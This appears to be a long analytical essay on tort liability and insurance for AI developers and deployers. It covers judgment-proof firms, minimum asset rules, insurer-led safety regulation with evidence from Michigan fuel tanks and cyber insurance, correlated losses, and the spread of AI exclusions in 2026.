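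Oil shipping provides more direct evidence of companies making themselves judgment-proof. Van 't Veld and colleagues report that companies owning a single ship held 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980, and 45.5% in 1991. If such a ship spilled its oil, victims could take the ship but not the rest of the fleet. Much of the increase may have come before the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, so the Act may not explain all of it. But shipowners were openly preparing for the Act's higher liability. One Texas oil trader offered to take on both ownership of refiners' oil and liability for it while it was at sea, for at least 10 cents a barrel.

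### Which developers could pay $20 billion?

Trout asked in 2025 which AI developers could survive an unexpected $20 billion liability, an estimate of the most commercial insurance a single company can buy. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have survived it, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably have gone bankrupt. So would Anthropic, unless it raised more money from investors. It was then worth about $60 billion and had annualised revenue of about $2 billion.

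Start-ups' finances can change quickly, so these results may not last. OpenAI's revenue, for example, rose from $200 million in 2022 to $3.7 billion in 2024. Trout expected the start-ups to become either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all. A continuing AI boom could make them rich enough to pay, but a bust could ruin them, and a major AI disaster might itself cause that bust.

OpenAI is harder to judge. Investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025, but by one estimate it lost $5 billion in 2024, and its own projections implied a loss of up to $14 billion in 2026. Trout thought OpenAI might be able to raise $20 billion after a disaster, but that investors might instead rush to sell their shares. The $300 billion valuation reflects investors' confidence when things are going well, whereas OpenAI would need their confidence just after it had caused a catastrophe.

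Trout considered Elon Musk's company xAI much less likely to be judgment-proof than other start-ups, partly because the world's richest man backed it, but his backing protects victims less than this suggests. Shareholders normally lose no more than they have invested, so victims with a judgment against xAI could not collect from Musk's personal fortune. Musk could choose to rescue the company, but victims could not force him to do so.

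A high valuation helps more with incentives than with compensation. At its March 2025 valuation, OpenAI's shareholders had $300 billion to lose, which gave them a strong reason to avoid bankruptcy. But victims would have to collect from what remained after the disaster. Much of a developer's value lies in software that would be hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and in employees who could leave for a rival. California, where many of these employees work, does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor.

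Trout concludes that a shortage of assets isn't the main thing distorting safety decisions at the leading companies. Trout expects that Musk and Sam Altman would act much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash, because both believe they are in a race of historic importance. That seems right about the race, but the $20 billion figure is based on what insurers can cover, which may be far less than the harm an AI system could do. Suppose a developer with $100 billion to lose has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. Halving that chance would be worth $5 billion a year to society, but the developer would spend at most $500 million a year on it. The richest developers could pay for a disaster on the scale of a major oil spill, but not for a severe pandemic.

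### Start-ups, deployers and subsidiaries

A small developer could be unable to pay for even an ordinary industrial accident. If it has $100 million and a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, it would pay only $500,000 a year to halve that chance. An insurance mandate would change its incentives far more than those of a large technology company, as bonds did for the smallest Texas drillers. The mandate might also put the developer out of business, because full cover without the precaution would cost about $100 million a year, which is everything it owns. Its closure would benefit society if its work was worth less than the harm it risked, but society might lose a useful product if the developer just couldn't raise the money for the premium in time.

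Deployers range from large banks to one-person businesses. A hospital group can pay for a mistake by an AI system that it uses to schedule operations, but a freelancer whose agent shuts down a city's water system cannot. The victims would then seek compensation from the developer, if they could show that it was liable too. As the last section described, developers use contracts to make smaller firms reimburse them for such claims. But without insurance, a firm can reimburse no more than it owns, so the developer could end up bearing most of the loss. This gives developers a reason to ask whether their customers are insured. Large companies already check whether developers are insured, and according to Trout, they rarely buy from one that doesn't carry general liability and cyber policies.

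A rich developer could copy the tanker owners by setting up a subsidiary to run its riskiest agents. If the subsidiary had $50 million and rented its computers and models from the parent, victims who sued it could collect little more than $50 million. They could still sue the parent for carelessness in building the model. But if the subsidiary had caused the harm, for example by giving an agent too much access, the parent might owe nothing.

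*Environmental Spinoffs* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) describes chemical and energy companies that moved liabilities for past environmental harm into separate businesses without enough money to meet them. A company cannot escape such liabilities just by closing the plant that caused them. An AI developer that discovered it had released a dangerous model might likewise try to separate that model from its profitable products before anyone sued.

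### Insurance, minimum assets or a liable parent

Instead of requiring insurance, a government could forbid firms to carry on a dangerous activity unless they hold a minimum amount of assets. If the minimum were $6 billion, every strictly liable firm that met it would have enough at stake to take the $30 million precaution. But the rule would shut out the firm with $2 billion, even if its work was valuable. Suppose its operation is worth $150 million a year. Without any rule, the firm would skip the precaution and cause $100 million of expected harm, leaving society a net gain of $50 million. The minimum would reduce that gain to zero. Compulsory insurance would raise it to $70 million if the insurer could see whether the firm took the precaution, because the firm would stay open and take it.

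Shavell finds that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the harm an accident would cause. A firm whose assets almost equal the harm it could cause already has nearly the right incentives, so excluding it does little good and may stop useful work. If insurers can see how careful a firm is, the best insurance requirement works better than the best asset requirement. If they cannot, an asset requirement may be better, because it does not weaken the incentives of the firms that remain. The choice therefore depends largely on how well insurers could judge an AI developer's precautions.

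A firm might respond to a minimum by raising more money rather than leaving, which makes the rule less harsh but still expensive. If the firm's investors expect a 10% return, and it keeps an extra $4 billion in safe bonds that pay 4%, meeting the minimum costs $240 million a year. The $10 billion policy costs only $100 million before the insurer's own costs, because an insurer can use the same reserves to back many firms that are unlikely to have accidents at the same time. Regulators would also have to subtract a firm's debts from its assets. Otherwise the firm could meet the minimum with borrowed money, and lenders with a claim on its assets might collect before the victims did.

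The law could also let victims collect from people or companies connected to the firm. Shavell finds that this reduces risk if they have their own money at stake and can control what the firm does. A parent company usually meets both conditions. If it had to pay whatever its subsidiary could not, it would gain nothing by moving dangerous work into a subsidiary with $50 million.

In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, Hansmann and Kraakman go further and argue that shareholders should be liable for the harm their companies do, each in proportion to their holding. If a company with $2 billion caused $10 billion of harm, someone who owned 1% of it would owe $80 million of the $8 billion shortfall. Investors would then have a reason to ask about safety before buying shares. But most shareholders in a large public company have no say in how it tests its models, and shares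 could end up with owners who have little money or live where the courts cannot reach them.

LoPucki objects in *Against Limited Liability* that collecting from every shareholder could take thousands of lawsuits. LoPucki would instead hold liable whoever actually controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act, whether or not they owned shares, which would usually take only one suit. Victims of an xAI disaster could then reach Musk's fortune if he controlled the company when it was careless. The rule would help victims less if the company's controllers were not rich. Courts would also need to take care in deciding who controls a start-up that depends on a large technology company for both money and computers.

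Neither kind of rule would stop a developer from handing risky work to a company it doesn't own or control, as refiners could have done with the Texas oil trader. Compulsory insurance would cover that case, because whoever ran the agents would have to carry it. It could also be combined with parent company liability, since a parent that had to pay whatever its subsidiary's policy didn't would have a reason to make sure the policy was large enough.

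## Do insurers make the firms they cover safer?

Compulsory insurance makes a firm with few assets more careful only if its insurer notices precautions and rewards them. Some insurers go much further by inspecting factories, writing safety rules and turning careless customers away, while others require little more than a completed form and payment.

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers already do much of the work of safety regulators, and sometimes do it better. An insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, while an agency doesn't pay for the accidents that follow from a bad standard. Once a customer has paid the year's premium, the insurer also saves money on every claim it helps to prevent. And an insurer that knows a cheap way to reduce claims can charge less than its rivals.

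Insurance weakens a firm's own reason to take precautions, so it makes the firm safer only if the insurer's efforts more than make up for that. Suppose an uninsured firm causes $80 million of expected harm a year. Once it buys cover, it takes less care, and the expected harm rises to $95 million. If the insurer's discounts and inspections then reduce the harm to $60 million, insurance has made the firm safer, which Trout calls a "net regulatory effect". If they reduce it only to $90 million, the firm is still more dangerous than it was without insurance.

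### What an insurer can demand

An insurer's simplest tool for reducing risk is the price it charges. Ben-Shahar and Logue, in a condensed version of their article for the Cato Institute, give the example of Lojack, a transmitter that helps to recover stolen cars. Car insurers often offer a 20% discount to owners who install it. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so it protects other owners too. A single owner has no reason to pay to protect other people's cars, but an insurer that covers many of them does.

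Pricing also leaves customers a choice. A regulator has to decide whether every warehouse needs sprinklers, whereas an insurer can offer each owner a discount equal to the cost of the claims it expects sprinklers to prevent. Owners will then install sprinklers wherever they cost less than the discount.

A deductible is the part of a loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything. It works well against small, frequent accidents but poorly against rare disasters. In the earlier example, a strictly liable firm needed more than $6 billion of its own at stake before the $30 million precaution was worth buying. If the premium didn't depend on whether the firm took the precaution, the deductible would also have to be more than $6 billion.

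Insurers can also inspect the firms they cover. Pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill handles its waste, and product liability insurers review designs, quality controls and warnings. Some insurers make a precaution a condition of cover. Many cyber insurers, for example, require multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity besides a password.

An insurer can also refuse to sell cover, which can close a business that needs insurance to operate. But the insurer may just be avoiding a risk it doesn't understand. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes insurance as "regulating by withdrawal", because American insurers are excluding AI losses instead of setting standards.

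Insurers often check the answers on an application only if the customer makes a claim. If the customer lied about something important, the insurer can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. This discourages lying at little cost to the insurer, but with liability insurance it could leave the victims unpaid. A law that made AI developers buy insurance would need to deal with that case.

### Why an insurer might not bother

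Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made the opposing case in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Sceptics like them think insurers' efforts mostly correct a problem that insurance created. Abraham and Schwarcz regard a deductible, for instance, as simply the absence of insurance for part of the loss. Trout thinks this underestimates deductibles, because even a small one can change behaviour a lot.

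Competition can also discourage insurers from investing in safety. Suppose an insurer spends $1 million teaching a chemical company to prevent leaks, which reduces the insurer's expected claims by $3 million a year. At the next renewal, a rival with no training expense to recover can offer the company a lower premium. An insurer that expects this may never pay for the training. Insurers competing for customers may also charge too little or ask too few questions.

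A liability insurer pays what its customer owes, which can be much less than the harm its customer causes. It can therefore save money by preventing accidents or by making them harder to prove in court. Trout cites a 2015 study by Shauhin Talesh, which found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims focused on coaching them to avoid lawsuits rather than on making their workplaces fairer. Trout also cites Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, who found strong evidence in 2004 that car insurance creates moral hazard.

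Nobody in this debate denies that insurers sometimes make their customers safer. They disagree about how often it happens and what it depends on.

### Leaking tanks in Michigan

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which can corrode and leak into drinking water. In 1988 the US government required tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover per leak, from either an insurer or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds, financed mainly by fuel taxes. Owners paid the same small fee, typically about $100 per tank each year, whether their tanks were new or rusting.

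By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares what happened next in the two states.

Private insurers charged much more for dangerous tanks. In 1997, two of them wanted $3,800 and $5,610 a year to cover a typical three-tank system from 1975, compared with $825 and $1,320 for a new one. A third insurer refused to cover the old system. These differences made some precautions profitable. A double-walled tank cost at most about $3,000 more than a single-walled one, but on one insurer's later price list it saved the owner more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, after discounting.

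| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from mid-1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's leak rate fell by 1.53 per 100 sites more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's earlier rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

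Owners had no real choice between the two systems, so the result can't come from careful owners preferring private insurance. Similar shares of sites closed in Michigan and Illinois, so Michigan didn't improve just because more of its stations went out of business. Owners with private insurance had some reason to hide leaks, because one insurer raised premiums by 10% to 20% after a leak. But hiding a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day, and buyers normally test the soil before buying a site.

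The switch may have had a somewhat smaller effect than these figures suggest. Michigan started with the highest leak rate of the three states, so it had the most room to improve. Federal law gave owners until December 1998 to protect old tanks against corrosion. Most owners in Michigan acted before that deadline, while many in Illinois waited for it. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from making the same improvements a few years sooner.

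The study also compares private insurance with a fund that charged careful and careless owners the same fee. It is good evidence that pricing by risk works better than a flat fee, but it doesn't compare insured firms with uninsured ones. A study of American drivers that Trout cites has a similar limit. Drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer, but they would have had insurance anyway.

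Small firms probably weren't very safe without insurance. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that fines do too little to make small tank owners careful, because they can escape the fines through bankruptcy. They can also use bankruptcy to escape damages, as the smallest Texas drillers could before the state required bonds.

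### Crashing cars to see what happens

American car insurers jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings of how well they protect people. The institute started long before the federal government published its own ratings, and Ben-Shahar and Logue say the institute's tests are often stricter than the government's. Insurers also lobbied for laws requiring airbags.

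Large insurers can share the cost of crash-testing new cars because they pay for so many accidents, whereas no individual driver would pay for the tests. Carmakers have less reason than insurers to fund this research, since competitors could copy what they learned and buyers would be less likely to trust a carmaker's own ratings.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) credits insurers with helping to cut American road deaths per mile by 90% over the twentieth century. It's hard to say how much they helped, because insurers introduced crash ratings only in the second half of the century, when roads, seat-belt laws and emergency medicine were also improving.

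Insurers that cover companies using AI could fund similar tests of developers' models. These tests would work best for dangers that buyers care about. People look up a car's crash rating because they will be riding in the car, but a bank choosing a coding agent has much less reason to care whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. Trout also thinks insurers rarely cooperate in this way.

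### What cyber insurers learned, and what they hid

Cyber insurance pays for the costs of data breaches and other attacks on computers. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. It hoped insurers would find out which defences worked and reward customers for using them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, describe how that hope failed. (Schwarcz is also one of the authors of the 2022 case against regulation by insurance.)

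The market grew, but most insurers never found a good way to tell a secure company from an insecure one. They relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts. A proper inspection would have needed experts that insurers didn't have, and customers and brokers pressed insurers to keep checks light.

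Most cyber insurers set premiums according to a company's revenue and industry because they had no simple measure of its risk. Two retailers with the same revenue might pay the same premium even if one spent $5 million more on security. A Michigan tank insurer, by contrast, could ask how old a tank was and what it was made of, which helped a lot in predicting whether it would leak.

Cyber insurers also lacked data. The law required companies to report breaches of personal information but not most other attacks, and many companies kept those quiet. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims did not predict future ones well. When claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers had to double or triple many customers' premiums.

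Insurers were partly responsible for the missing information. After a breach, an insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record or share which safeguards were in place, because people suing the company could use the record as evidence. Insurers therefore can't always learn from their own claims which defences work. According to Trout, the lawyers have sometimes even stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company. This makes the company harder to sue, but it may not learn how to prevent the next breach.

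Trout argues that cyber insurers have done better than this suggests. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet insurers paid out only about 32% of that year's cyber premiums in claims. They priced the market as a whole well enough to profit, even if they couldn't tell which customers were riskier. But their policies also excluded or limited many of the worst losses, which helped them stay profitable.

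Trout blames the later jump in losses on the COVID-19 pandemic, but part of the ransomware surge came in 2019, before the pandemic. Trout's evidence of recent progress is more persuasive. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have largely agreed on some basic defences to require.

Neither side measures whether insured companies suffer more or fewer breaches than they would without insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff studied what insurers do and found that they missed many chances to improve security, but this can't show that companies would have been safer uninsured.

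### When Trout expects insurance to help

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the new market for AI insurance, but finished the research for the 2025 paper before joining. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative funded the paper. The company might gain from greater demand for AI insurance, but Trout's preferred policy would probably give much of the business to a new insurer owned by AI developers.

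Trout begins by asking what is already wrong with a firm's incentives. If a firm already took the right amount of care, insurance could only make things worse, but an insurer might correct a problem that stops the firm from taking enough care. The best-known such problem is a shortage of assets, though Trout thinks others matter more for the leading AI developers.

A developer that pays for safety research also helps its competitors. Suppose a $40 million research project would save each of five developers $15 million in expected damages. No developer would pay for it alone, although together they would save $75 million. An insurer that covered all five would have a reason to pay, because it would save the whole $75 million in claims. Developers also share a reputation. A disaster at one could turn the public against the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power,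 but each developer would prefer the others to pay for preventing it.

Another problem is overconfidence. People tend to neglect very unlikely disasters, and start-up founders tend to be optimists. The developer willing to move fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Managers may also expect to leave before any disaster happens. An annual premium turns a distant, uncertain loss into a bill due this year.

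Insurance does less to improve safety when customers are at risk, because they already put pressure on the seller. Trout therefore sees the most potential for insurance to reduce the risk of rare catastrophes that harm third parties.

Whether insurers make firms safer depends partly on the customer and the risk. Inspecting a few large companies is cheaper than inspecting thousands of small ones, and insurers pay particular attention to policies worth more than about $100 million. They can learn about small losses from claims, but they have to study catastrophic risks beforehand because one catastrophe could ruin them. They struggle with harms that appear decades later, such as those from asbestos, and with harms that criminals cause. Their difficulty with criminal harms matters for AI because many of the feared catastrophes involve someone misusing a model.

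Specialised insurers also tend to do better than general ones, and even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that they can reduce losses. American nuclear insurers, for example, employ engineers who inspect the plants. Mutuals, insurers owned by their customers, usually have the best records. Their customers keep the savings from fewer accidents and have a reason to watch each other.

Trout's evidence that insurance seems to reduce catastrophic pollution is weaker than it looks, because it includes the Michigan tank study, in which the average leak cost $125,000 to clean up. Trout defines a catastrophe as costing more than $100 million. Tank insurers also had data from thousands of leaks, whereas an insurer trying to price an AI disaster has no past disasters to learn from.

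### A $2 billion policy for a few developers

Trout considers a government requirement that many developers and deployers buy about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. Insurers would probably compete to sell it and learn from claims. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest companies would use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive has little independence, so it is unlikely to tell its parent to slow down.

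Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to carry insurance, and only against specified catastrophes that harm third parties. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, and captive insurers would not count. The policy could not exclude threats such as biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure.

Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover for around 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year. At 8%, the premiums would equal the limit in twelve and a half years, so insurers must either think a total loss is quite likely or have little confidence in their own estimates. Trout expects that they wouldn't sell policies with limits well above $500 million.

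Trout therefore wants the developers to form a mutual. It could borrow engineers from its members, pay for safety research and set rules that no member could ignore without risking its cover. If the developers refused, the government could make existing insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association, a pool for risks that no insurer will cover alone. Trout expects this to cost developers more, which would give them a reason to form the mutual first.

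A mutual's owners would be the companies it had to supervise, and those companies are racing each other. No single developer would control the board, but they might all prefer lenient rules. Trout points out that courts deciding negligence often judge a firm by what others in its industry do, so a mutual covering the whole industry could reduce its members' liability by keeping everyone's standards low. Strict liability would remove that incentive, because members would pay for the harm they caused regardless of how their precautions compared with other firms'.

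The size of the policy also limits how much its price can encourage precaution. A $2 billion policy gives a developer with few assets about the same incentive as having $2 billion of its own to lose. In the earlier example, that was too little to justify the $30 million precaution. Most of the safety benefit would have to come from the mutual's rules and research.

### Prices, lobbyists and regulators

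Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers would find AI risk even harder to price than cyber risk. There are few records of past harm, the technology changes quickly, and experts don't agree on which safeguards work. They make an exception for areas such as self-driving cars, where crashes are visible and frequent enough for insurers to count.

Trout replies that insurers can test AI systems cheaply by trying to make them misbehave, and that even crude prices can help. Suppose a developer's premium depends only on how many people use its models. Doubling its users would earn it another $60 million but raise its premium by $100 million, so it doesn't expand. But taking the $30 million precaution wouldn't lower its premium. Trout is therefore right that crude prices can limit how much a developer does, but they don't reward it for being more careful, as Schwarcz and Wolff correctly point out.

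Insurers could still insist on particular precautions. Schwarcz and Wolff mention a 2025 IBM study in which 97% of companies that had suffered a breach of an AI system had no access controls on their AI. An insurer could require these controls without a sophisticated risk model. The figure alone doesn't show how much the controls would help, though, because many companies without a breach may also have lacked them.

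Insurers do worst with dangers they haven't thought about. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but property insurers hadn't realised how exposed they were and suffered heavy losses. Trout therefore suggests that the law could require an AI insurer to search systematically for new threats. Governments didn't foresee the long lockdowns either, and Schwarcz and Wolff accept that regulators would face many of the same difficulties as insurers.

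Trout also considers whether insurers would lobby against stricter liability once the law required developers to buy their policies. Trout notes that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, and that courts often award more when a defendant is insured. A study Trout cites, of American limits on lawsuits from the 1970s and 1980s, found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. This is somewhat reassuring, but those insurers had many competitors and customers, whereas a mutual owned by the leading AI developers would share its owners' political interests.

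Schwarcz and Wolff's most important warning is that governments may rely on insurers and put off regulation. California required companies to disclose data breaches in 2002, but Congress didn't pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks until 2022. Schwarcz and Wolff think much of that delay happened because the government expected insurers to collect the data. Trout shares the worry but argues that private rules can also lead to public ones, as when insurers campaigned for airbags. All three want AI companies to tell the government more about their safeguards.

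The Michigan evidence supports requiring those reports early. Tank owners there had to report any leak promptly, state officials inspected 30% to 40% of sites each year, and federal rules set minimum standards for the tanks. Private insurers charged less for safer tanks, but the government already made leaks hard to hide.

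## Will insurers cover AI at all?

Michigan could require petrol stations to rely on private insurance because insurers were willing to sell it. In 2026, many American insurers asked regulators for permission to stop covering harm from generative AI. If insurers widely stop covering it, AI companies could be unable to buy the insurance that a law requires them to carry.

### Nine tests of an insurable risk

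In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, applied the criteria to generative AI.

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | The difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Without proper testing, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
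| Maximum loss | A worst case it can pay for | Faulty code could disrupt many firms at once |
| Average loss | Moderate losses in a typical case | Fines and reputational damage can be large |
| Frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate the odds | There are few past cases so far |
| Information | Customers who don't know far more than it does | It struggles to check how a customer uses and manages AI |
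| Premiums | A price that covers claims and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
| Limits | Policies large enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer large ones |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some AI content is harmful or biased |
| Law | Clear legal rules | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

Generative AI fails three criteria for insurability (maximum loss, average loss and information), according to *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a summary of the same research. CSIS, a Washington think tank, gives two conflicting versions of this result. Its main discussion lists the same three failures, with five other criteria under strain and one causing little difficulty. Its list of key judgments replaces average loss with frequency and puts the other six criteria under strain. The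 summary shows that the main discussion lists the correct three failures. On frequency, the Geneva Association expects enough losses in the medium term for insurers to learn from.

The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective, and they cover business risks such as false output, copyright claims and fraud. An engineered pandemic would rate far worse on maximum loss, and insurers could not wait for several such pandemics to occur before estimating their probability.

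CSIS probably exaggerates the problem with average losses. It says that one kind of failure, a system confidently producing false content, has cost anything from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. But Anthropic was settling claims over pirated books, not false output. An insurer could price the two risks separately, as it does fire and theft.

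Insurers' lack of information about their customers is harder to dismiss. Suppose half of an insurer's customers use AI carefully and each claim $10,000 a year, while the careless half each claim $50,000. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone at least $30,000 to break even. The careful firms then drop their policies, and the insurer loses $20,000 a year on each customer that stays. Economists call this adverse selection. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, the firms most interested in AI cover were the heaviest users of AI and those that had already had serious failures.

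### A thousand firms and one model

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 firms each use a different AI system, and each has a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs $10 million. An insurer covering all of them would expect ten failures a year, costing $100 million in total. The chance of more than 20 failures in a year is less than 0.2%, so the insurer could almost always pay every claim if it had $200 million in premiums and reserves.

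Now suppose all 1,000 firms run the same model, which has a 1% chance a year of a defect that makes them all fail. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but there are no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion of claims in the other. An insurer with $200 million could pay only 2% of those claims.

Correlated losses like these make insurance more expensive even though the average loss is unchanged. Suppose the insurer's investors want a return 6 percentage points a year higher than its reserves earn in safe bonds. Each firm's premium would be about $106,000 if failures were independent, but about $660,000 with the shared model, because the insurer would need $10 billion available.

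Insurers can reduce this cost by using the same reserves to back unrelated risks such as hurricanes, though this helps less as AI becomes a larger part of what they insure. They can also sell smaller policies. If each firm had only $1 million of cover, the defect would cost the insurer $1 billion instead of $10 billion.

Real losses would fall between these two cases, because firms use the same model for different things. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who says insurers can't afford one AI provider's mistake turning into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. A single customer can also produce correlated claims. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes an AI vision system on a production line that passes an entire defective run, so one error becomes thousands of identical claims.

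Cyber losses can also hit many companies at once, so the contrast with AI is less sharp than CSIS suggests. CSIS argues that correlation sets AI apart, since a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. But by Trout's figures, the NotPetya attack cost about $10 billion worldwide and the 2024 CrowdStrike outage cost tens of billions. Insurers still sell cyber cover, though with limits and exclusions.

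### Policies that never mention AI

Suppose a warehouse bought general liability insurance, which covers injuries to visitors, before it used any AI. A robot taking instructions from a language model then breaks a visitor's leg. If the policy neither includes nor excludes AI, the insurer will probably have to pay, although it did not consider this risk when it set the premium. The industry calls this silent cover. The law firm Jones Day (2026) gives another example, in which a cyber or property policy might cover business lost when an AI logistics platform fails.

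Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites a report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is silent, meaning that their policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude it. CSIS attributes a matching figure for AI agents to a July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The underwriting company sells explicit AI cover, so it gains if customers distrust silent cover. But the reinsurance broker Lockton Re had also concluded in February that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks.

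Silent cover can pay victims, but it does nothing for safety, because the insurer neither asks about the firm's AI nor charges more if it is dangerous.

Victims can't rely on this coverage either. Some cyber policies cover the actions of a "user", and if "user" means an employee or contractor, the policy may not pay for what a rogue AI agent does. Courts can also read old policies narrowly. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

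### Permission to exclude

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard forms on which most American general liability insurers base their policies. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "advertising injury", such as defamation, if the harm arises out of generative AI. Another removes cover only for advertising injury. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes a third, which removes cover for injury and property damage caused by a firm's products and completed work.

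The scope of the exclusions is open to dispute. ISO defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", and a court might have to decide whether a camera system that only passes or rejects parts creates responses. A small use of AI may be enough to lose cover. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job. If the estimate contributes to an accident, the exclusion could apply.

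The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with an exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a defendant could lose its cover, and with it the money to pay the claim, if the injured person merely alleges that AI was used. The injured person's lawyer would then have a reason to leave AI out of the claim, which would make AI accidents harder to count.

More than 60 American insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests by April, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites the news site The Information. Rosanes reports that by the end of July the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had found 4,078 state-level records of exclusions, up from zero in mid-2025, and that 2,369 of them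 were in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one.

These figures measure permission to exclude AI, which insurers may not use. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to apply the exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, expected rapid adoption but said insurers might hesitate, because businesses now use AI everywhere and could prefer a rival's policy without the exclusion. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not explicitly address AI.

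CSIS also illustrates the retreat with a table, but the table is poor evidence of one. It lists 14 AI dangers against eight kinds of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. The Geneva Association adapted it from a table that Aon published in 2023, before ISO wrote its exclusions, and nobody would expect some of the combinations to be covered, such as product recalls under an employment policy.

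### The autumn of 2026

In October, after the AI agents' attacks on outside companies, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, still warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle said there had been very few claims so far. His colleague Nick Studer added that AI would often be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. Marsh makes money by arranging cover, but Studer's point holds for any firm that uses AI in most of its work.

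AI-assisted cyberattacks also rose that autumn. Cyber insurance can cover a company that criminals attack using AI, so it may be better protected than a company whose own agent goes wrong. But these attacks undermine the assumptions behind the premiums. William Altman of CyberCube, quoted by CSIS, explains that ransomware used to require a paid team, which limited how many attacks were worth running. If an agent can do the team's work for almost nothing, small firms that criminals used to ignore become worth attacking. The time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use by attackers also fell, from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026, so an insurer that checks a customer's security once a year learns little about the customer's defences during the rest of the year.

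Insurers' clearest response to AI risk was still to exclude it. ISO had confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. That month Erin Kenneally, whose start-up aims to help insurers price AI, said that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) also reports Kenneally's finding that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If that is right, cyber insurers learn little from their usual questions about how safely a company uses AI.

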